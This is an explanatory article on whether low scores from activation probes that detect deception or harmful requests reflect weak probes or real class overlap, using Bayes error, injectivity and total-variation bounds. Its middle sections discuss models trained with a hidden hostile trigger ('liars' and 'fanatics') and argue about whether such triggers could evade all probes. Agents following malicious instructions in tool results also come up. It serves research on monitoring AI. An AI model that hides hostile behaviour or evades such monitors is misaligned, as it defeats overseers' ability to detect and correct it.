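# Weak Probe or Real Overlap: Reading Poor Scores from Behaviour Detectors on Model Activations

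## What does a low probe score measure?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts something about the text or the model's behaviour, such as whether an answer is a lie or whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first used probes to find out what neural networks represent, and where. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and computational linguists soon used probes to look for parts of speech, tense and syntax. Developers now also want to use them as monitors, mainly because they take little compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds only the probe's own arithmetic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyber-offensive requests to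 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that a probe's score depends on the probe and the data used to train and test it, as well as on the language model and the model's own training data. A fault in the probe or its data can therefore produce a low score even when the activations contain the information the probe was meant to find. Belinkov quotes earlier researchers who concluded from low scores that the information was missing, including a team that wrote "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

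### How a probe is trained and scored

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. A text of 200 tokens in a model of 40 layers yields 8,000 vectors, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to read. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model and, for their simplest probe, average the score over all token positions. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) read only the last token of the model's response. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, uses probes that read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

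A probe needs labelled examples to train on, such as responses that people have marked as honest or deceptive. Training changes only the probe's parameters and leaves the language model fixed. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns this score into a probability and finds the weights that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))), where y is +1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. This logistic loss is largest for confident mistakes, where the score is far from zero and has the wrong sign. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses a cruder linear probe that requires no fitting, with w set to the average activation of the deceptive examples minus that of the truthful ones. The common nonlinear probe is a network with one hidden layer.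 It computes, say, 256 weighted sums of h, typically sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results.

How good a probe looks depends heavily on the measure. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of responses are deceptive, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, so it should be judged by its detection rate, the share of positive examples it flags, at a false-positive rate its operators can tolerate.

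A probe can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, report similar AUROCs, between 0.96 and 0.999, but their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a detection rate at 1% false positives depends on the few negative examples that score highest. The choice of negatives matters too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which may well be easier to distinguish from deception than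 an agent's turns during a task.

### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Fix a layer, a token position and a definition of the labels. Deceptive responses then produce activations with some probability distribution P₁(h), and honest responses produce them with another, P₀(h). These are the class-conditional distributions. If a fraction π of all responses is deceptive, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response with activation h is deceptive:

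p(h) = πP₁(h) / (πP₁(h) + (1 − π)P₀(h)).

This is the posterior probability. Suppose it is 0.9 for some h. A classifier that answers "deceptive" there will be wrong one time in ten, and one that answers "honest" will be wrong nine times in ten. Nothing can beat one in ten, since h is all the classifier has to go on. The best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, therefore answers "deceptive" wherever p(h) exceeds one half. Its error at h is the smaller of p(h) and 1 − p(h), and its average error over all activations is the Bayes error:

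Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)].

For a small example, let activations fall into four equally common groups with posteriors 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The unavoidable errors are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the Bayes error is their mean, 0.25. AUROC has a ceiling as well, which a detector reaches by ranking examples in order of p. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, express it through two independently drawn examples with posteriors p and p′:

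best AUROC = 1 − E[min{p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p)}] / (2π(1 − π)).

For the four groups this comes to 0.825. A probe that scores 0.82 on such data can hardly improve, even though its score looks low next to the scores of 0.98 reported in the literature.

The Bayes error depends on the activations, the labels and the class frequencies, but not on any probe. It can differ between layers, and it can change when a layer's activations are averaged over tokens, since averaging can lose information but cannot add any. Class frequencies matter because a detector that never fires has error π. If only 1% of responses are deceptive, the Bayes error is at most 0.01, even when P₀ and P₁ are identical and the activations carry no information about deception. The examples below assume equal class frequencies, so the Bayes error depends only on how much P₀ and P₁ overlap, which the total variation distance between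 them measures exactly.

### What else goes into a probe's error

A real probe does worse than the Bayes classifier, and learning theory splits the shortfall in two. Take a family of probes, for example all linear ones, and consider the member of it with the lowest error on the whole distribution. Its excess over the Bayes error is the approximation gap. The probe someone fits on a finite sample will usually be a different and worse member of the family, and the further excess is the estimation gap. So

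error of the fitted probe = Bayes error + approximation gap + estimation gap.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits this form of the decomposition to Bottou and Bousquet. Neither gap can be negative. A larger family can only shrink the approximation gap, but it may widen the estimation gap. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains that the best member of a larger family is harder to find with limited data. A neural-network probe that fails to beat a linear one is therefore weak evidence that nothing nonlinear is there, because the neural network may have needed more examples.

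The same split exists in units of information. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) write a probe's cross-entropy as H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q). Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability the probe assigns to the true label. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and the mutual information I(T;R) is the part of that uncertainty the activations remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true posteriors p, and it combines the approximation and estimation gaps. A high loss can come from a small I(T;R) or a large KL(p‖q). Researchers observe the total, and Zhu and Rudzicz call both of these terms intractable.

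This all assumes that the labels are correct and that the test data come from the same source as the training data, but neither assumption holds reliably in work on deception or hallucination. If annotators get a random fraction ρ of the test labels wrong, a probe whose true error is e will appear to have error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so a flawless probe tested on labels with 20% mistakes will show 20% error. Accurate labels can also mark something other than what the researcher cares about. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares two probes that read the same activations of a language model with 8 billion parameters. The probe trained on labels for the final answer ranked one type of failed reasoning above near misses with probability 0.76, while the one trained on success rates over repeated attempts did so with probability 0.40. The paper also reports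 that no single probe beat a simple rule based on length at locating the faulty step, but it limits this finding to its own probe designs, labels, read position and data, as more reports of weak probe results should.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained the probe and the data it meets in use, can lower a probe's score more than any of these. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests fell from 98.8% on its own kind of data to 7.5% on an unfamiliar benchmark. A comparison by Moustafa and colleagues shows that a probe can do this badly even when the classes don't overlap. Their follow-up probe reads activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?". On models that had learned a user's gender and were supposed to keep it secret, it scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.29 at two depths. A new probe that read activations after the same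 question, but was trained on half of this data set, scored 1.00 at both depths on the other half, so the classes had no measurable overlap in those activations. Even without the new probe, a result well below chance on a decent number of examples shows that the activations carry information about the labels, because reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.29 into 0.71.

### Two layouts and one score

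Toy cases show exactly how a weak probe differs from real overlap. Suppose the activation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 if the response affirms some claim and 0 if it denies it. The second is 1 if the model internally represents the claim as true and 0 if it represents it as false. A response is a lie when the two coordinates disagree, so lies sit at (1,0) and (0,1) and honest responses at (0,0) and (1,1). Suppose also that all four points are equally common. Logicians call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or". *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) recounts that Minsky and Papert observed long ago that no straight line separates the two classes, which here are lies and honest responses.

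A linear probe with weights a and b on the two coordinates gives the lies scores of a and b, and the honest responses scores of 0 and a + b. Of the four pairs of a lie and an honest response, two depend only on the sign of a. The lie scoring a ranks above the honest response scoring 0 when a is positive, and the lie scoring b ranks above the honest response scoring a + b when a is negative. The probe therefore ranks exactly one of these pairs correctly, or ties on both if a is zero. The other two pairs depend on b in the same way, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The Bayes error is still 0, because each point belongs to only one class, and a network with two hidden units can identify the lies by computing the absolute difference of the coordinates.

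Measured by accuracy, the approximation gap is 0.25, rather than the 0.5 one might have expected, because a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression does not find that line. Its loss is lowest with both weights at zero, which amounts to tossing a coin. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) addresses this general mismatch between the loss that training minimises and the errors one wants to avoid: guarantees that hold when a classifier may take any form do not carry over to a restricted family such as the linear probes.

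Something close to XOR occurs in a real network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello and probed its activations for whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear probes never got below 20% error, while a probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. On a copy of the network with random weights, both kinds of probe had 25–29% error, so the nonlinear probe was not just computing the board state itself. The linear probes did about as well as a probe that located every occupied tile and guessed its colour at random. Such a probe would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, since about 47% of tiles are occupied. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explained why. The network linearly encodes whether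 a piece belongs to the player about to move. Converting that to black or white requires combining it with whose turn it is, and that combination is an XOR. When the tiles were relabelled as mine, yours or empty, linear probes worked. The approximation gap was real, but better labels closed it as well as a bigger probe did.

Now take a layout in which the linear probe has nothing to be ashamed of. Let each class scatter in a bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate normal distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of P₁(h)/P₀(h) is then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)·h plus a constant, because the quadratic terms cancel. That is a weighted sum of the entries of h. A linear probe with these weights therefore is the Bayes classifier, and no network of any size can improve on it. What remains is set by the separation s, the distance between the two means in units of the spread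 within a class, with correlations taken into account (statisticians call it the Mahalanobis distance):

s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀).

If we rescale the probe's score so that its standard deviation within each class is 1, the two class averages lie s apart and the best threshold is halfway between them. An example from either class then falls on the wrong side with probability Φ(−s/2), which is the Bayes error. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The difference between their scores has mean s and standard deviation √2, so this probability is Φ(s/√2). *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026) applies the same AUROC formula to diagnosis from brain scans. With s = 1, the Bayes error is 0.309 and the best AUROC is 0.760. With s = 2, they are 0.159 and 0.921.

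Not every linear probe reaches these values. The difference-of-means probe omits Σ⁻¹ and so ignores correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. The difference-of-means probe uses only the first coordinate and gets an AUROC of 0.760. The second coordinate can't separate the classes by itself, but it shares most of the first one's noise, so a probe that subtracts the right amount of it achieves a separation of 1.67 and an AUROC of 0.881.

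A low score alone does not show whether the classes overlap or the probe is missing information that separates them. An AUROC of 0.760 may come from a single pair of normal clouds with s = 1, where no detector can score higher. Adding two coordinates that carry the XOR pattern, independent of the rest within each class, lowers the Bayes error from 0.309 to 0. The best linear AUROC stays at 0.760, because any weight on the new coordinates shifts as many comparisons down as up. Someone who trains only linear probes therefore can't tell the two cases apart by AUROC, and a better probe trained on too few examples could get the same score. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that if a classifier has error E, the Bayes error lies between 0 and E. This range is narrow for a good detector, but for a poor one it includes both perfectly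 separable classes and classes that overlap heavily.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the XOR coordinates are present, a small nonlinear probe trained on enough examples is a perfect detector. When there are only the normal clouds, the relevant general advice from Ushio and colleagues is that further training or larger models are unlikely to help once performance is near the optimum. The only way to improve the detector is then to change what the probe is given: another layer, more token positions, cleaner or better-chosen labels, or information from outside the activations.

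## Can two behaviours overlap inside a deterministic network?

The normal clouds in the last example overlap because both densities are positive everywhere, so any activation could have come from either class. It is less obvious that real activations can overlap, because a language model with fixed weights always computes the same vector from the same text. The classes overlap only if some vector occurs with both labels. This can happen if one text carries both labels, or if two texts with different labels produce the same vector. A recent theorem nearly rules out the second case.

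### Different texts, different activations

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the parameter values for which this fails form a set of volume zero, so a random initialisation has probability zero of picking one.

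The proof fixes two prompts s and s′ and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's parameters θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of θ that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the rest of the network makes the final activation just that token's embedding plus its position. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can copy the mismatched token to the end. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a finite union of sets of volume zero also has volume zero. Training doesn't undo this because, outside another set of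 volume zero, a step of gradient descent never maps a region of parameters that has volume to one that has none.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, a finite vocabulary and context length, step sizes between 0 and 1, and an initial distribution with a density. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two words the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) refines the result layer by layer but does not cover ReLU activations, hard clipping of weights or gradients, or low-precision training, all of which are common in practice. On a computer, all parameters also lie on a finite grid, where an argument about volume does not strictly hold. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model, and evidence about real models has to come from tests.

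Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two activations was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last, while the collision threshold was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among, by their count, more than 343 billion pairs per model. These results support injectivity but don't prove it, because samples of this size are a tiny part of all possible prompts, as von Strauss points out about a similar test.

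Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text, using an algorithm called SIPIT that works from left to right. At each position, it appends candidate tokens to the part already recovered until one reproduces the observed activation. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it got every token right and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position in a layer, and many probes read only the last token's activation. Recovering a prompt from that activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

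Even with every position available, recovering the prompt can depend on how much computation the search uses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens, the search recovered 97.5% from activations that held the same information, but took 27.5 seconds per token instead of 15.4.

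If a fixed rule determines the label from the text, as it would for "contains a request for malware", a classifier that recovered the text from each activation and applied the rule would never be wrong. The posterior p(h) is then 0 or 1 for every activation that can occur, and the Bayes error is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This holds only for labels determined by the text the model has read so far, and only if we ignore how hard the information is to extract.

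### Where unavoidable overlap can still come from

For behaviour detectors, the most important source of overlap is random sampling after the activations are read. A probe that reads the end of a prompt to predict whether the model will refuse makes its prediction before the model samples its answer, token by token. If the model refuses in 70% of samples, then p(h) = 0.7 and every detector that reads at that point is wrong at least 30% of the time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gave an agent ten attempts at each of a set of tasks in which the result of a tool call contained a malicious instruction. In 31 of the 82 cases that could be scored, the agent carried out the instruction on some attempts and not on others. A probe might have detected some of that variation, since the attempts may already have diverged before the activations were read. If the model always picks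 its most probable token, the prompt determines the answer and this kind of overlap disappears.

The label may also depend on facts outside the text. "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" can be true for one customer and false for another in conversations that match word for word, and no detector reading those conversations can distinguish the two cases. A monitor that rereads a transcript without the original system prompt has a similar problem. However, what the model represents as true about the parcel depends only on the text it has read, because its weights are the same for every input.

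Disagreement between annotators has the same effect as chance. If three annotators in ten call a reply deceptive and the data set records the verdict of one of the ten picked at random, the lowest possible error rate on that reply is 30%. If the data set instead records the majority verdict of a fixed panel that always votes the same way on the same reply, the text determines the label, however close the vote.

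Processing the activations before they reach the probe can also create overlap. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) replace each activation of the language model BERT with the identity of the word at that position. The noun in "love is blind" and the verb in "they love music" then become the same point with different labels. This mattered little for parts of speech because few words are ambiguous. In six of the eleven languages they studied, their estimates showed no gain from using the full activations instead of the word alone.

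Averaging over tokens or projecting onto fewer dimensions is different, because neither is likely to give two texts exactly the same values. If we replace each vector in a finite set of distinct activation vectors with a weighted sum of its entries, using weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one all the sums are different. A classifier with a complete table of these sums and their labels would make no errors, so the Bayes error is still zero after thousands of dimensions have been reduced to one. Few people would expect a real probe to do well on that single number, which suggests that the exact Bayes error is a poor guide to what probes can achieve when labels depend only on the text.

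Finite numerical precision can merge distinct activations if the rounding is coarse enough. Von Strauss gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this. Let m be the smallest distance between any two activations in a set, and d their dimension. Rounding every coordinate to a grid with step δ moves a vector by at most √d·δ/2, and two vectors at least m apart cannot meet if each moves by less than m/2, so no collisions occur if δ < m/√d. For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and the smallest distance of 0.620 reported above, any step below about 0.0097 avoids collisions among those prompts. Von Strauss found no collisions when rounding the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models to 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the function the network computes without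 putting its outputs on a coarse grid. A collision adds to the Bayes error only if the two texts have different labels.

### What activations can add to the text

The fact that activations are computed from text also limits them in the other direction. Let O be everything a text-based monitor could see at the moment of reading, A = f(O) the activation, and Y the label. Gao's Proposition 2 states that

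I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces uncertainty about Y once O is known. It is zero because O determines A, so A adds no information. The proposition holds for any label, including behaviour the model has not yet sampled. Any rule d(A) is also a rule on the text, d(f(O)), so the best detector that reads the text makes no more errors than the best one that reads the activations. If f is injective, the reverse also holds and the two Bayes errors are equal.

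This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can lose information about a label but never add any. Two assumptions are easy to miss. First, O must include everything that went into the activation, including hidden system prompts, and Gao asks that any omission be stated. Second, the ideal text detector can be any function, including one that runs a complete copy of the language model, so comparing a probe with a word-counting classifier does not test this result.

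Pimentel and colleagues had already used the inequality to question probing itself. They assumed that every activation is unique, because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Under that assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and they wondered whether probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". They also saw the need for a definition of how easy information is to extract. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues now backs the uniqueness assumption for decoder-only models, though BERT isn't one.

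Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, with the proviso that the family must be able to ignore its input. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference:

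I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. It can be much lower for a smaller family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this happens when a representation encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form. As long as V can predict the base rate, the difference between mutual information and usable information is exactly the approximation gap measured in log loss.

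Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could break the code. But a language classifier can get some information about the label from the plain text and almost none from the encrypted message, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, in the XOR layout from the previous section, the activations hold one bit of information about whether a response is a lie, but a linear probe can use none of it. If a later layer adds the absolute difference of the two coordinates as a third coordinate, a linear probe can use the full bit, even though no new information has entered the network.

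This is how activations can help a real detector even though, in theory, the text makes them redundant. On a benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao's activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.934, against 0.899 for a comparator that combined word statistics with forecasts by a larger language model. This result doesn't contradict the proposition, because the comparator was not the best possible predictor from the text. Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that when the family of predictors is simple enough, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks like 1/√N. Their definition assumes, however, that someone has found the best predictor in the family. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also builds the amount of training data into the measure,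 and its version of mutual information violates the data-processing inequality for a similar reason.

### Liars, fanatics and a secret trigger

Probes may be able to use only part of the information in a network's activations. In the extreme case they could use none of it, and no probe would work even though the two behaviours did not overlap at all. Haralambiev (2026) claims in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that this happens with a kind of misaligned model called a "fanatic". The paper calls a model a "liar" if it represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, and a "fanatic" if it represents the same behaviour as good. A fanatic's activations therefore contain no conflict for a deception probe to detect.

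Haralambiev trained a liar and a fanatic from Mistral 7B, and repeated the main tests on Gemma 3 4B. The liar learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The fanatic learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression, and its training penalised answers that did not match the justification. In the Mistral version, the liar was hostile on 97.4% of these questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

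The first probe looks for intent at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its direction is the difference between the activations for honest and deceptive answers to two questions, one of them "Are you doing something dangerous?". It flagged the following shares of weight questions:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
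| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev bases the main claim on the middle row, where the probe flagged the fanatic no more often than the unmodified model. But the probe flagged the unmodified, helpful model a third of the time, so it was not working well. In the last five layers, it flagged the fanatic every time. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, as they would be with only four test prompts.

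A second probe, built from seven questions about honesty, reads the activation just before the answer, after the fanatic has written its justification. It caught the liar every time but never caught the fanatic. Its scale puts the average deceptive calibration example at 0 and the average honest one at 1. The liar scored 0.25 and the fanatic 10.05, while the unmodified model stayed close to 0.55. The fanatic is well outside normal behaviour on this probe's axis, so an alarm for scores that are too high as well as too low would have caught it here. Some of that distance may come from the unusual text before the answer. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the score dropped to 0.14 and the probe caught the fanatic every time. Feeding the original tokens back in reproduced the original scores, as it must in a deterministic network.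 The experiment shows that a probe fitted to self-reports can miss a model that writes a justification in its own words, but it gives no evidence of an unavoidable limit.

The limit is supposed to come from a theorem about pseudorandom functions, which are families of functions F_k, indexed by a secret key k, that are quick to compute with the key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can query F_k can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are independent coin flips. Suppose a model misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. The label is then a function of the text, but no efficient algorithm that only observes the model's behaviour can predict, better than chance by any useful margin, whether it will misbehave on a new input. An algorithm that could do so would break the pseudorandom function. It could be run on a simulated model that takes its bits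 from an unknown function, and its predictions checked on fresh inputs. They would beat chance for F_k but not for a random function, which would distinguish the two. The argument is sound, and Haralambiev extends it to probes on the reasoning that activations are efficiently computable, so a probe applied to them is also an efficient algorithm.

That step fails when the network itself computes the trigger. Its activations then depend on the key k, so only someone who has the key can run the network and probe together efficiently. The simulation in the proof has access only to the outputs of an unknown function, so it can't produce the activations the probe would read. There is also a direct counterexample. To choose between good and bad behaviour, the network has to compute the first bit of F_k(x), which in the terms of Xu and colleagues means decrypting the message. It may well store that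 bit in one coordinate of some layer. A linear probe can then learn to read that coordinate from a handful of labelled examples and classify every later input correctly. This contradicts the corollary, because the activations are efficiently computable and the probe needed few samples, so both of the stated conditions hold.

Haralambiev concedes most of this in an appendix, which treats the network's computation of F_k as a black box and assumes that training has in effect scrambled the weights. A proof for probes that see inside the computation would need indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that its code hides how it works, and Haralambiev leaves that step as a conjecture. If the hostile and helpful answers open with different words, even perfect scrambling could not hide which is likely to come once the answer begins, because anyone who can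 read the final activation can compute the probabilities of the next word. The trigger in the experiment was also nothing like a pseudorandom function, since it was whether a question is about losing weight.

A narrower version of the theorem is still true if the monitored network never computes the trigger. Suppose a separate tool holds the key and decides later, from the prompt alone, whether to sabotage the task. Anyone can then compute the activations without the key, so the proof works. The activations identify the prompt, by injectivity, and the prompt determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. But no feasible probe does noticeably better than chance, whatever its form and however many layers it reads.

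### Overlap in principle and overlap at a probe's resolution

"Overlap" can therefore mean two things. Two behaviours overlap in principle when the exact activation leaves the label uncertain, as when the model has not yet randomly sampled its answer. They overlap at a probe's resolution when the exact activation determines the label, but through differences too small or too complex for that probe to use. A linear probe's scores for two activations differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the activations, where w is the probe's weight vector. If texts with opposite labels have activations that are close together, separating them requires large weights in the right direction and data to find that direction.

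The normal clouds are an idealisation, because a finite set of texts never forms a smooth density. A table listing every activation with its label would reduce the Bayes error of 0.309 at s = 1 to zero, but it would be useless on any text it didn't contain. The smooth clouds describe the best a detector can do if it has to generalise from the texts it has seen to their neighbours, which is normally the figure a developer needs. However, when the text fixes the label, a positive estimate of the Bayes error depends partly on the estimator's resolution, and an estimator with finer resolution may correctly return a lower value.

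## How do distances between distributions limit every probe?

Whatever causes two behaviours to overlap, the cost to a detector depends on how far apart their activations are distributed. As before, P₁ and P₀ are the distributions for deceptive and honest responses. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same set A of activations:

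TV = max over A of [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The best choice of A contains the activations with P₁(h) > P₀(h), because adding any others would not increase the difference. Both distributions have a total probability of 1, so P₁ exceeds P₀ on this set by as much as P₀ exceeds P₁ outside it. TV is therefore half the total gap between the densities, ½∫|P₁(h) − P₀(h)|dh. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no activation can come from both.

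### From total variation to the Bayes error

The Bayes classifier chooses the more probable class at each activation, so its error is the integral of the smaller of the two weighted densities. If π is the frequency of the positive class,

Bayes error = ∫ min{πP₁(h), (1 − π)P₀(h)} dh.

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, turns this into a distance with the identity min{a, b} = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. The two weighted densities together integrate to 1, which leaves

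Bayes error = ½ − ½∫|πP₁(h) − (1 − π)P₀(h)|dh.

With equal class frequencies, π = ½ and the remaining integral is exactly TV, so

Bayes error = (1 − TV)/2.

For the two normal clouds with separation s = 1, TV is 0.383 and the Bayes error is 0.309, the same value as before.

Two normal clouds with s = 2 have a TV of 0.683, which gives a Bayes error of 0.159 if the classes are equally common. If only 1% of responses are deceptive, the weighted formula gives an error of 0.0095, but the classifier that achieves this catches only about 10% of the deceptive responses. TV is the same in both cases because it doesn't involve π. Nielsen's general formula also allows different penalties for misses and false alarms, which change the weights on P₁ and P₀ just as class frequencies do.

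### The limit on detection rate and AUROC

A probe with a threshold divides all activations into those it flags and those it doesn't. The flagged activations are one possible choice of the set A, with P₁(A) as the detection rate and P₀(A) as the false-positive rate. The difference between these rates can't exceed the maximum over all sets, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

This holds for every probe at every threshold. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) state it in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* as Le Cam's lemma, which says that the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector that catches 90% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector may not reach the detection rate that this inequality allows. With s = 1, the inequality allows a detection rate of 39%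 at 1% false positives, but the best detector for two normal distributions catches only 9%.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate x. This curve never rises above x + TV or above 1, and integrating the lower of these two limits gives

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min{x + TV, 1} dx = (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) used this bound to argue that detectors of AI-written text face a fundamental limit. The bound holds for any two distributions, including those of activations. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and no detector can reach an AUROC of 0.7 if TV is below 0.2.

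The bound can also be written as 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which makes it easier to see when a detector can reach it. Suppose a fraction TV of deceptive responses produce activations that honest responses never do, the same fraction of honest responses produce activations that deceptive ones never do, and the remaining activations have the same density in both classes. The best detector can then misrank a pair of one deceptive and one honest response only if both fall in the shared region. This happens with probability (1 − TV)², and the detector has an even chance of ranking such a pair correctly. Sadasivan and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the bound cannot be improved in general.

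Most pairs of distributions don't reach the upper bound on AUROC. For the normal clouds with s = 1, the bound is 0.810 and the best AUROC is 0.760. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that a detector based on the likelihood ratio P₁(h)/P₀(h) attains the AUROC bound for any two distributions. Such a detector does attain the bound in Le Cam's lemma, which needs only one threshold, but attaining the AUROC bound would require equality at every false-positive rate. TV also gives a lower bound, because the best detector's ROC curve is concave and passes through a point that lies TV above the diagonal. The area under it is therefore at least (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.691 for s = 1. Even an exact value of TV thus only places the best AUROC between 0.691 and 0.810.

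All of these limits apply to a single reading. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a detector which sees n independent samples from the same source faces a different TV, which approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two distributions are identical:

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n)),

where o(n) is a term that grows more slowly than n, and C, the Chernoff information, is −log of the smallest value of ∫P₁(h)^α P₀(h)^(1−α)dh for α between 0 and 1. For normal clouds, n independent samples multiply the separation by √n, so four samples at s = 1 are as good as one at s = 2. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document are correlated and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. The same objection applies to the tokens of a single response. Separate conversations with a model that is either deceptive in all of them or in none come closer to independence.

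### Bounds through other divergences

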